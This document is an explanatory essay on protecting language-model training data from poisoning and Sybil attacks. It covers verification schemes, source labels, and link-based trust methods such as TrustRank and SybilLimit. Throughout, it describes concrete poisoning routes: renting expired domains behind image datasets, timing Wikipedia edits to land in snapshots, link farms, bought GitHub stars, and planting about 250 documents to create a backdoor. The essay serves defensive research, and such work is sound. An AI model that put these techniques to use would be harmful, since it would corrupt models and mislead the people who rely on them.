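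Developers bear the cost of paid crawling, which would be hardest for small developers to afford. At one cent per page, a snapshot of two billion pages would cost \$20 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit such as Common Crawl. Developers who can pay for only some pages might prefer sources they already know. Publishers also have to provide a bank account to receive money, and ninety websites that share one account are easy to recognise as the work of one owner, even if nobody can tell from their text.

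## Would it help to tie web text to verified people or organisations?

A shared bank account exposes the owner of ninety websites because the bank checked who opened it. Douceur thought that a network needs this kind of authority to certify identities. For web text, an authority could certify that a page comes from a particular domain, a particular organisation, or some single person, and each type of certificate would stop different attacks.

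### Domains that change hands

The web already ties text to domains. Every crawled page comes with its address, and most sites hold a certificate showing that the server controls the domain. But the issuer of an ordinary certificate doesn't check who owns the domain, and some issuers charge nothing.

Domain names are also rented, so if an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and publish at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this in datasets of captioned images. The makers of collections such as LAION-400M publish a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. An attacker who rents a lapsed domain can replace the images there while the captions stay the same, and everyone who downloads the dataset later will get the replacements.

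The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was selling it. The last column below gives the least that an attacker could control for \$1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for \$1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
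| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending \$60 a year on expired domains. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in that time.

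Carlini and colleagues also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They sent back no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none.

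They recommended that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now do this, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind LAION-400M, computed hashes in early 2023 because of the study. Its revised collection, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries and includes only images that match their hashes. But three large datasets released after the study's first version have no hashes. Checking hashes also removes many harmless images. Of the 2.9 million images in an older dataset that were still online, 1.8 million no longer matched the originals, often because a site had resized or re-encoded them.

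Common Crawl stores the text it fetches, so someone who buys a domain cannot alter old snapshots but can supply the text for the next one. The new owner also inherits the domain's reputation, which Carlini and colleagues call residual trust, so any extra weight given to old domains would also apply to the new owner's text. Comparing pages with hashes of their earlier versions does not help, because legitimate pages change often too.

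Even a domain that never changes hands may publish text from strangers, as Graf and colleagues showed with comments. Wikipedia is the most valuable example. Its volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but training corpora use snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and the snapshot software processes articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it minutes later.

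By their conservative estimate, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way, though they expect limits on editing would keep him below that figure. The median for other languages was 8.2%. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections trusted moderators made in that time, it would remove about 90% of bad edits before release. Saving the articles in random order would also help, but less if the attacker has Sybil accounts that restore his edits.

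### Signed text

A digital signature can tie a text to an organisation wherever the text appears. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard's records, called manifests, contain statements about a file's origin, a hash of its content, and a signature. Anyone can recompute the hash, which will not match if even one letter has changed since the signing.

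C2PA designed the standard mainly for images, video and sound, whose files have room for extra data. C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 still listed text as a format that could not hold a manifest. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) dated 5 January, includes a method for plain text. By the summer of 2026, version 2.4 had three methods, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library from a company that helped write the standard:

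| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Invisible characters at the end |
| Source code, configuration files and similar | A marked block inside a comment |
| Web pages | The page's header, either in full or as a link |

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between two ways of drawing the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, so each can stand for one possible value of a byte. A manifest of 5,000 bytes becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes, more than the text of most blog posts. But the manifest survives when someone copies and pastes the text.

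Unicode experts Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the committee that maintains the standard that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. The committee discussed the scheme's fragility, security and conformance in January 2026 and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026). C2PA itself reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library.

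Most signed web pages would therefore carry the manifest in the header, which curation tools discard when they extract the main text. A developer would have to check signatures before extraction and store the result with the document. The preferred version in Encypher's library only links to the manifest, so the crawler would have to fetch a second file. If the manifests are embedded in the text as invisible characters, two copies of an article with different manifests have different fingerprints, and a filter for exact copies would keep both unless it stripped the manifests first.

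Even a valid signature may not identify the author. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, the signature comes from the vendor of the software or device that made the record. If one person wrote forty pages in a popular editing program, the pages would carry the same vendor's signature as forty pages that forty people wrote in it. The extension lets people or organisations add proof of their identity.

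If publishers tied their text to verified organisations, an attacker would need a separate certified organisation for each false identity. That costs more than a domain and leaves records that investigators can search, though the attacker could still register shell companies. State media would easily pass verification, and so would the genuine Chinese newspapers that print government scripts. A newspaper's signature would also cover readers' comments unless the newspaper left them out of the signed part of the page.

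Constable and Hadley suspect that the haste is partly due to the EU's AI Act, which requires AI companies to mark generated text in machine-readable form. A mark that reliably identified text from commercial chatbots would help a developer find cheap fake pages, but an attacker can remove invisible characters with one line of code or use an open model that adds none. Almost everything honest people write will also be unsigned, so a missing signature is hardly evidence of anything.

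### One credential for each person

A third way is to prove only that a real person is behind a text. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that let people show online services they are human without giving their names. The issuer, such as a government office, must give each person at most one credential. Services must also be unable to link a person's activity across sites, even if they share data with each other and with the issuer.

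These requirements seem to conflict, because a site has to recognise a returning visitor without learning who she is. Cryptography can reconcile them. The visitor's phone generates a secret number $s$, and the issuer checks her passport and signs the number without seeing it. When she joins a site, her phone computes a pseudonym:

$$N = \mathrm{hash}(s \mid \text{site})$$

The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the site check that $N$ comes from a signed secret but reveals nothing else. Her pseudonym on a given site never changes, so the site can limit her to five posts a day or ban her for good. She has a different pseudonym on another site, and nobody can match the two without $s$.

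Limiting each person to one pseudonym per site works well for a forum or a shop. Sunday Riley's employees, who opened three accounts each at Sephora, would have been limited to one. It works less well for a corpus, because a person who writes on a hundred blogs has a hundred pseudonyms. The developer cannot link them, which protects the writer's privacy but also hides a Sybil attack spread across many sites.

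The developer could ask each author for one pseudonym that covers the whole corpus. He would then know how many pages each person wrote, but he would also know that the author of a political blog is the person asking about an illness on a health forum. Cryptographers can avoid this with numbered tokens. For each page, the author's phone computes

$$N_i = \mathrm{hash}(s \mid \text{corpus} \mid \text{year} \mid i), \qquad 1 \le i \le k$$

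and proves that $i$ is no larger than $k$ without revealing it. If she uses the same $i$ twice in a year, the same token appears twice and the developer drops one of the pages. She can therefore contribute at most $k$ pages a year, and nobody can tell which of them share an author.

A limit of $k$ documents per verified person or organisation would stop an attacker from gaining anything by spreading pages over more sites, which the cap on pages per domain failed to do. But $k$ is hard to choose. A journalist may publish 300 articles a year and a forum moderator several thousand posts. A limit high enough for them would also let one attacker plant the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

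### Systems in use

The largest system built for this purpose is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. It photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb, checks that they haven't enrolled before, and gives them a separate pseudonym for each application. Its operator, which has an interest in the figure, says World passed 12 million verified people in 2025, or about 0.2% of people online.

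Regulators have slowed its growth. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt in March 2024, and Brazil's agency banned payments for iris scans in January 2025, saying that money can undermine free consent.

India's Aadhaar system shows how well an issuer can enforce one credential per person on a much larger scale. The government has issued about 1.4 billion Aadhaar numbers, and it checks fingerprints and irises to prevent duplicates. India's auditor general reported in 2022 that the issuing authority had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019. That is about 0.04% of all the numbers issued at the time, but it excludes undetected duplicates. Aadhaar is not a personhood credential in Adler and colleagues' sense, because people use the same number across services.

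The European Union is trying to make digital identity widely available while protecting privacy. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and lets users use a pseudonym wherever the law does not require their name. That year, a group of cryptographers objected that the planned signatures would let services and issuers link a user's visits, and recommended anonymous credentials instead.

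Apple has gone further with a weaker test. Since 2022 its devices have been able to give websites anonymous tokens in place of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines. The tokens verify devices rather than people, so someone with ten phones counts ten times. None of these systems attaches its proof to the text a person publishes, so a crawler cannot collect it.

### Real people with rented names

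A credential shows that a person exists, but she may still be wrong or have copied the claim from somebody else. The credential also cannot show who wrote the text, because a person can paste in anything.

People can sell or rent their credentials too. In 2023 the press reported a black market in World accounts, at around \$30 each. If the developer accepts 100 pages per person each year and 1,000 honest pages discuss a subject, an attacker needs eleven credentials to outnumber them, which would cost \$330. That is more than the \$120 or so that domains would cost under a cap of 100 pages per domain, but it would not deter a company promoting a face cream.

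Issuers can make renting out a credential riskier. If it also gives access to the owner's tax records or medical files, she will hesitate to hand it over. Issuers can also make it expire each year, so that the buyer has to come back. But the owner can still keep the phone and approve the buyer's posts herself for a few cents each, and nobody could detect this from the outside.

A hostile state has an easier method, because it can issue credentials to people who do not exist. Suppose a country of 10 million people issues 11 million credentials. At 100 pages a year each, the extra million could add 100 million pages a year to the corpus, equal to about 3% of the web pages in Dolma 3's final mix. A developer could compare the number of credentials in use with independent estimates of the country's population, but citizens living abroad could also account for a 10% excess. Outsiders cannot check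 whether a sample of holders are real people, because the system hides who holds each credential.

The developer can refuse credentials from issuers he does not trust. He would then judge a few hundred issuers instead of millions of websites. But refusing a government's credentials would shut out everyone who lives under it, including its critics. The government could also still get text into the corpus by paying or ordering its real citizens to post.

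Hardly any page in the web snapshots used for Dolma 3, which end in December 2024, could have carried proof that a person wrote it. A developer who accepted only verified text would therefore have to discard almost the whole web. Requiring credentials only for new text would leave the archive as it is, although attackers cannot add pages to old snapshots.

### Privacy and exclusion

The main privacy objection is that people who publish anonymously need to be sure that nobody can identify them. The proposal's mathematics protects the pseudonym itself, even if the issuer and every site collude. But sites can still link a person's accounts by her network address or writing style. An issuer that scans irises also holds data that people cannot change if it leaks, though an office could check passports instead.

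A harder objection is that the system may be misused once it exists. Services that now require no credential could start to demand one, and governments could press issuers to reveal who has enrolled or to cancel dissidents' credentials. Adler and colleagues list free expression and checks on issuers' power among the problems that designers have to solve. Cryptography cannot stop an issuer from refusing someone. The usual answer is to have several independent issuers, so that nobody depends on one. But if a person can get a credential from each of five issuers, an attacker gets five identities for every person he recruits.

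Many people could not get verified. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but no smartphone, or are refugees whose government would not help them. Defenders of credentials propose to keep them optional, which works for a forum that can offer another way in. But in training, giving verified pages more weight leaves less for the rest. If a tenth of the pages on a subject carry credentials and count double, the other nine tenths fall from 90% of the total weight to 82%. The penalty is mild, but it would fall mostly on people in poor countries and people with good reasons to hide their identity.

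### Training on labels

A developer could keep unverified text at full weight and start each document with a label naming its source, so that the model can learn to treat sources differently. Some models already favour official sources when a prompt names them, but that leaves open whether labels in the training text change what a model learns.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models on invented biographies, with facts such as birthplaces and employers. They measured each model's capacity, meaning how much of this knowledge it could later recall for its size. In some runs, seven eighths of the training text was junk, consisting of biographies of too many other people for any model to memorise. In others, the junk remained, but each useful biography began with a special token that stood for a domain name such as wikipedia.org. The table shows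 how far capacity fell compared with a model that saw each useful biography 100 times and no junk.

| Times each useful biography appeared | Junk, no label | Junk, useful text labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold loss | 2-fold loss |
| 300 | 3-fold loss | No loss |

Allen-Zhu and Li put a token in front of useful biographies in their training data. The models weren't told what the token meant, but they learned to remember the text after it because those facts came up again. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest putting the domain name in front of every document. Their labels were perfect, however, because only useful biographies carried the token. Their junk was also random, whereas an attacker's pages repeat one another, so the models would learn to remember those facts too.

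Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on real web text. They put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the finished models would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Adding "en.wikipedia.org" to a prompt made the models less likely to produce harmful text. Gao and colleagues did not repeat their runs, though they argue that the variation between runs should be small, and they did not study how post-training changes the effect.

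An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved the models' answers to general-knowledge questions. No page in the training text came from that site, so the improvement must have come from the name itself. An attacker could probably exploit this by choosing a name that sounds like a reference work. The Social Design Agency planned sites that resemble Wikipedia, presumably for human readers, but a model that sees domain names might be misled in the same way.

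A later result suggests that training with labels has a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known grammars, so that the researchers could control exactly what the labels revealed. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, probably because they could rely on the labels for this during training. With longer prompts they caught up. People often ask chatbots short questions, so this weakness could affect them, though Gao and colleagues' final training phase without labels may reduce it.

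Neither experiment tested whether a model believes some sources more than others, but Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They further trained language models on short definitions that gave well-known people or things meaningless code names, together with questions and answers about those code names. Every definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the answers, while those that began with the second did not, so a model that relied on the second kind would do worse.

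The researchers then trained the models on definitions of new code names, without any questions or answers. Some definitions began with the reliable string and some with the other. When the researchers asked about the new names, the models had made more use of the definitions that began with the reliable string, even though nothing in the second phase rewarded them for preferring either one. They had learned in the first phase which text was worth learning from. The effect also appeared in models trained from scratch, and it tended to be stronger in larger models and with smaller batches.

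Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations. Training may have changed the models so that they learn less from text after the unreliable string. Alternatively, the models may store both kinds of definition and ignore the unreliable ones when they answer. In the second case, false claims from poisoned text would stay in the model, and a prompt that imitates the attacker's source might bring them back. The dependence on batch size is also a concern, because developers pretrain large models with batches of many documents.

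All these experiments used labels that occurred many times, so the model had plenty of evidence about each one. A Sybil attacker can put two or three pages on each of a hundred domains, so that the model learns next to nothing about any of them. A label such as "verified person" or "signed by a registered publisher" would solve that problem by covering millions of pages, but pages published with a rented credential would get the same label as honest ones. Labels for individual publishers are more informative, but most small sites have too few pages for a model to learn how reliable they are.

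The developer would also have to write the labels themselves, using tokens that cannot occur in ordinary text. Otherwise an attacker could begin their own page, or a comment on someone else's, with the words that mark a trusted source.

No published experiment seems to have combined source labels with a Sybil attack. One could plant the same false claim on a hundred unverified domains, train one model with source labels and one without, and ask both about the claim with no label in the prompt. The model trained with labels might learn not to state the claim by default. The labels might also make no difference, because training on all hundred pages would still make the model more likely to repeat the claim.

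## Can links and endorsements separate honest sites from fake ones?

A website with three pages gives a model hardly any evidence of its reliability, but links from other websites may provide more. A link is a weak endorsement, and a developer can collect links without asking publishers to sign, pay or prove anything. Search engines have ranked pages by their links since the late 1990s, and spammers have forged links for nearly as long.

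### PageRank and link farms

PageRank is the method with which Google began. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues at Stanford described it in 1998. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it:

$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

Here $r(p)$ is the score of page $p$, the sum runs over all pages $q$ that link to $p$, $\omega(q)$ is the number of links on $q$, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web. The constant $\alpha$ is usually 0.85, so each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a base score of $0.15/N$, even if no page links to it.

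That base score is a gift to anyone who can make pages for nothing. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 pages that all link to one target page. Nobody links to the 1,000 pages, so each has only its base score, but together they raise the target's score to 851 times what it would otherwise be. He can do better by linking from the target back to all the others, so that the score circulates. With $k$ pages in the farm, the target then reaches

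$$r = \frac{1 + \alpha k}{(1+\alpha)\,N} \approx \frac{460}{N} \quad \text{for } k = 1{,}000$$

The average page scores about $1/N$. A page that no honest site links to therefore scores 460 times the average, and doubling the size of the farm nearly doubles that score.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) measured how much spam appeared at different levels of PageRank. It sorted the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003 into 20 groups, from highest PageRank to lowest, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top group had 86 sites and the next had 665. Gyöngyi inspected 50 random sites from each group. Almost 20% of the second group was spam, and the share peaked at about half in the ninth and tenth groups.

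### Starting from trusted sites

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and his co-authors proposed, changes one term of the PageRank formula. It takes the base score away from ordinary pages and divides it among a few trust seeds, which are pages that a person has inspected. A farm of 1,000 pages then has no score to pass on, so the attacker gains nothing until a site with some trust links to him. The method relies on the observation that people who make good pages seldom have a reason to link to bad ones.

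A useful seed should lead to many other sites, so the researchers ran PageRank with all the links reversed and examined the top-ranked sites. Many were spam. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a volunteer-run catalogue of the web, partly to benefit from its huge number of links. After the researchers dropped every site that no major directory listed, about 7,900 of the top 25,000 remained. They inspected the first 1,250 and kept 178. A seed had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company.

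With these 178 seeds, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were. The method was weaker further down the list, and 31% of the usable sites in the eleventh group were spam. In the sample, 86% of the sites in the top ten groups were good, but a search engine that kept only those groups would have lost 45% of the good sites. Gyöngyi judged every site himself, a possible source of bias acknowledged in the paper.

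More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero. This hardly matters to a search engine, because such sites would appear far down the results anyway. But a developer who weighted training text by trust would drop more than two fifths of all sites without knowing anything bad about them.

File-sharing networks had a similar problem with fake files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, let each participant rate the others by the files it has received from them. A participant's ratings always add up to 1, so nobody can hand out more trust by giving higher marks. The score of participant $j$ is

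$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the rating that $i$ gives $j$, and $p_j$ is positive only for a few pre-trusted peers. The formula has the same structure as TrustRank's, with ratings in place of links and pre-trusted peers in place of seeds.

In simulations where 40% of the participants supplied only fake files and rated one another highly, the scores cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Roughly half of those were honest mistakes. Without pre-trusted peers, the cheaters' ratings of one another would have raised their scores considerably. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, because a single cheater among them would make the scores unreliable.

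A more patient attacker did better against EigenTrust. In one simulation, some of his peers supplied only good files and passed the trust they earned from honest users to partners that supplied only fakes. The attacker needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when the same peers mixed good files with bad. A website that reprints accurate news and links to its owner's other sites would have the same effect. Gyöngyi and colleagues had seen spammers do this with copies of Unix manuals, which attracted honest links and hid links to spam.

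Newcomers start with no trust, so EigenTrust gives them a chance by sending 10% of downloads to participants with a score of zero. An attacker can fill this pool with thousands of Sybils, each of which uploads one fake file and returns under a new name, so honest newcomers are rarely chosen. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making it harder to join, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA, but this defense is weaker now that software can solve many of those puzzles.

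### Why somebody has to choose a starting point

PageRank treats all pages alike, whereas TrustRank and EigenTrust treat a few participants differently from the start. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that scores are, as Traupman puts it, "invariant under relabeling of nodes". It is Sybilproof if nobody can use fake nodes to catch up with someone who ranked above them.

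To prove this, suppose Carol's site ranks above Mallory's. Mallory copies the whole network, using one Sybil for each site and the same links between them. The original and the copy have identical patterns of links, so a symmetric function, which scores sites only by those patterns, has to give Carol's double the same score as Carol's site. Mallory owns the double, so he now has a site that scores as high as Carol's without a single link from an honest site. Nobody will copy the entire web, but the proof shows that no symmetric function can remove the weakness.

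If the function measures trust from one chosen node, copying the network no longer helps an attacker, because trust still starts from the original node and not its duplicate. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such functions, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which they are Sybilproof. In one well-known example, maximum flow, each link has a capacity, like a pipe, and a site's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the chosen node.

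Suppose three honest sites link to the attacker's site, each of these attack edges has a capacity of 1, and the rest of the honest network can carry as much as needed. The attacker's site then scores 3. No Sybil behind it can score more than 3, because everything that reaches the Sybils has to cross those three links. But the function calculates each score separately, as if the other Sybils did not exist. If the attacker links his site to 1,000 Sybils, with a capacity of 3 on each link, all 1,000 score 3.

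In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) object to Cheng and Friedman's definition because, under maximum flow, the combined score of the Sybils grows with their number even though no Sybil outscores its owner. That may be harmless for a buyer looking for the one seller with the best reputation. In a training corpus, however, the pages' weights add up, so a developer who used these scores as weights would give the attacker a total of 3,000.

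A developer needs to limit the Sybils' total influence, and can do so by making them share whatever influence reaches them. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes a system called SumUp that does this for votes on web content. SumUp collects all the votes through one common flow, so that votes compete for the capacity of the links they cross. With three attack edges of capacity 1, the attacker gets about three votes, whether he has ten Sybils or a million. When the researchers applied SumUp to records from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, they found strong signs of manipulation in many stories that Digg had marked as popular.

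TrustRank has a limit as well, because each site divides its trust among the sites it links to. Let $f$ be the trust that arrives over the attack edges and $S$ the total trust of all the attacker's sites. If those sites link only to one another, they pass on $\alpha S$ and get all of it back, so

$$S = \alpha S + f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S = \frac{f}{1-\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 0.85$, the total is 6.7 times the trust that arrives, regardless of the number of Sybils. The table compares the methods when three attack edges each deliver one unit of trust.

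| Method | Highest possible score of one Sybil | Total for 1,000 Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, calculated separately for each site | 3 | 3,000 |
| One flow shared by all voters, as in SumUp | 1 | 3 |
| Trust divided at each link, as in TrustRank | 10.8 | 20 |

The 10.8 comes from two of the attacker's sites linking only to each other. Trust keeps returning to the first site, which ends up with 3.6 times as much as it received from outside. Stannat and colleagues cite a similar attack on personalised PageRank, a version with a single starting node, as a reason not to call it safe. In their networks, a higher score brings the attacker more free work from others, so the attacker can benefit repeatedly from a boost of this size. The risk is lower for a developer who weights text by trust, since the boost doesn't grow with the number of sites.

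If each site's weight in the corpus is its trust score, an attacker cannot increase his share by buying more domains, as he could with a cap on pages per domain. But a backdoor takes so little text that this limit would hardly matter. If a corpus of 3.15 billion web pages came from 50 million equally trusted sites, each would supply 63 pages, and an attacker would need only as much trust as four sites to place the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

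### Random walks and the number of attack edges

In 2006, Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons published SybilGuard, a method that uses social networks to identify fake accounts. It assumes that an attacker can create any number of identities but cannot easily make real people befriend them. The honest users and the Sybils therefore form two regions connected by only a few friendships, called attack edges.

SybilGuard sends a route from each user through the network, from friend to friend. Each user randomly matches incoming links to outgoing links once, so that routes arriving by the same link always leave by the same link, and routes arriving by different links leave by different ones. An honest user accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. In a well-connected network of $n$ honest users, routes of roughly $\sqrt{n}\log n$ steps almost always do. A Sybil's route has to cross an attack edge to reach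 an honest user's route, and because the matching is fixed, all routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path afterwards. The honest user can therefore recognise these newcomers as a group, and accepts at most one group per attack edge, with no more members than a route has steps.

For a million users, that is still a group of a couple of thousand. SybilLimit, which Yu and others published in 2008, replaces the long route with many short ones of about $\log n$ steps and looks only at the last link of each. Suppose a network has 10 million links, counting each direction separately, and both the checker and the newcomer send out 9,500 short routes. If the routes end at random links, the two should have about nine end links in common:

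$$\frac{9{,}500 \times 9{,}500}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 9$$

The chance that they have none is about one in 8,000. The checker also counts how many newcomers it has accepted through each of its end links, and rejects more once a link has had far more than its share. This keeps large numbers of Sybils from getting in through the few links their routes can reach. SybilLimit accepts on the order of $\log n$ Sybils per attack edge, which Tran and colleagues put at 10 to 30 in a system with a million users. With three attack edges, 30 to 90 of the 1,000 Sybils would get in. Under Douceur's vouching rule, a handful of accepted fakes could admit all the others.

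These guarantees are weak when there are many attack edges. Yang, Wilson and colleagues checked this in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) on Renren, then one of China's largest social networks. They studied more than 100,000 fake accounts that their own software had found and 560,000 more that the company had caught. Few of these accounts had a link to any other fake account, and most of those links were accidental. The fakes had instead sent friend requests to real people, who accepted about a quarter of them. A fake that sends 100 requests therefore gets about 25 attack edges. At 10 to 30 Sybils per edge, SybilLimit's bound would allow at least 250 fakes for each one that exists, so the bound holds without excluding any of them.

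Viswanath, Post and colleagues had reported another weakness a year earlier in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*. They compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a related method, and found that despite their different designs, all four rank users by how well connected they are to the trusted starting user. In effect, they look for the community around that user, and ordinary software for finding communities did about as well. The methods work if the honest users form one tight community and the Sybils are outside it. Real networks consist of many communities, so honest people in a distant one can look just like Sybils. An attacker can also get more Sybils accepted by linking to people close to the starting user than by linking at random.

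An attacker can probably get links from other websites more easily than friends on Renren. They can post links in comments, buy them from a site's owner, or rent an expired domain to which old links still point. Since 2005 search engines have let sites mark links in comments so that rankings ignore them, and a developer could skip the marked links too. Unmarked links are not all endorsements, however. A newspaper that exposes a fake news site may link to it as evidence, and in a graph of links this looks the same as a recommendation. Some of Wikipedia's links to Pravda sites may be of this kind.

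### Links, votes and stars in training corpora

Common Crawl can fetch only part of the web, so it has to decide how many pages to take from each site. It publishes graphs of the links between hosts, ranks them by harmonic centrality, and uses the ranking when it plans a crawl. A host's harmonic centrality is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \ne x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from host $y$ to host $x$. A host that many others can reach in a few clicks scores highly.

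The formula treats all hosts alike, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it. A link farm alone achieves little, since 1,000 hosts that link directly to a target add only 1,000 points. One link from a popular site adds far more. Suppose 100 million hosts are each three steps from the popular site, giving it about 33 million points. The attacker's site is then four steps from all of them and gets 25 million. If it links to 1,000 Sybils, each of those is five steps away and gets 20 million. The popular site's score is not divided among the sites it links to, so every Sybil gets 60% of it, just as every Sybil got the full 3 under maximum flow. This calculation ignores any separate spam filter, and a high rank only makes Common Crawl fetch more of a site's pages. But DFRLab considers a rise in rank one of two likely reasons for the growth in captured Pravda pages.

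Other developers have relied on votes. To find web pages that people thought worth reading, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on pages linked from Reddit, a large discussion site. It used only links from posts with a score of at least 3, meaning upvotes minus downvotes. This produced 45 million links and a corpus of about 8 million documents. A new Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so anyone with two extra accounts could have raised a post to the required score. Nobody seems to have tried, and there was little reason to, because the collection ended in December 2017, before anyone outside the company knew of the rule. An attacker today would know the rule and have a motive to exploit it. In 2020 an enlarged version of this collection made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix but only about 4% of the available text, so each page in it also had more influence on training.

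Some collections of computer code have selected projects by their stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. The Pile took code only from projects with more than 100 stars, and the training data for PolyCoder, a model from 2022, came from projects with at least 50. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* searched the site's public records from mid-2019 to the end of 2024 for accounts that had done almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. It found some six million suspicious stars on roughly 18,600 projects, an average of more than 300 per project, which is enough to pass either filter. Most of the suspicious stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware.

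The Pile and PolyCoder predate the sharp rise in fake stars in 2024. Later developers had another reason to be wary of filtering by stars, because a version of SantaCoder, an open code model from 2023, did worse on programming tests when trained only on projects with at least five stars. If sellers charge ten cents a star, 100 stars cost \$10, and, like a domain fee, that price stays the same however many files the buyer puts in the project.

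A GitHub star from an account created yesterday counts as much as one from a programmer with a ten-year record, and the same was true of the Reddit votes. A developer could instead start from some trusted accounts and collect the stars through a shared flow, as SumUp does, using GitHub's record of who follows whom as the graph. But people follow strangers on GitHub freely, and if fake accounts can get followers as easily as they got friends on Renren, the limit on fake stars would again be too high to be useful.

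### Who picks the trust seeds

Every method that limits the attacker's total trust needs a starting set of trusted sites, called seeds. The same limit applies to any group of sites that receives few links from outside, including honest ones. Suppose all the seeds are English-language sites, English sites pass 0.1% of their outgoing trust to Welsh ones, and Welsh sites link only to each other. The Welsh sites together then hold about 0.6% of all trust. If the developer makes one of 50 seeds a Welsh site, their share rises to about 2.6%. That choice would affect the amount of Welsh in the training data several times as much as all the links from English sites do.

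The people who choose the seeds can judge only sites they can read. Gyöngyi and colleagues could not evaluate 43 of the 1,000 sites in their sample, most of them East Asian, because they had no English translation. They also required that an identifiable institution control each seed, which favours a state broadcaster over a blogger who writes about the same government under a false name. In a language such as Uyghur, where state media supply much of the text online, the sites that most clearly meet this requirement may be the ones a careful developer would want to balance with other sources.

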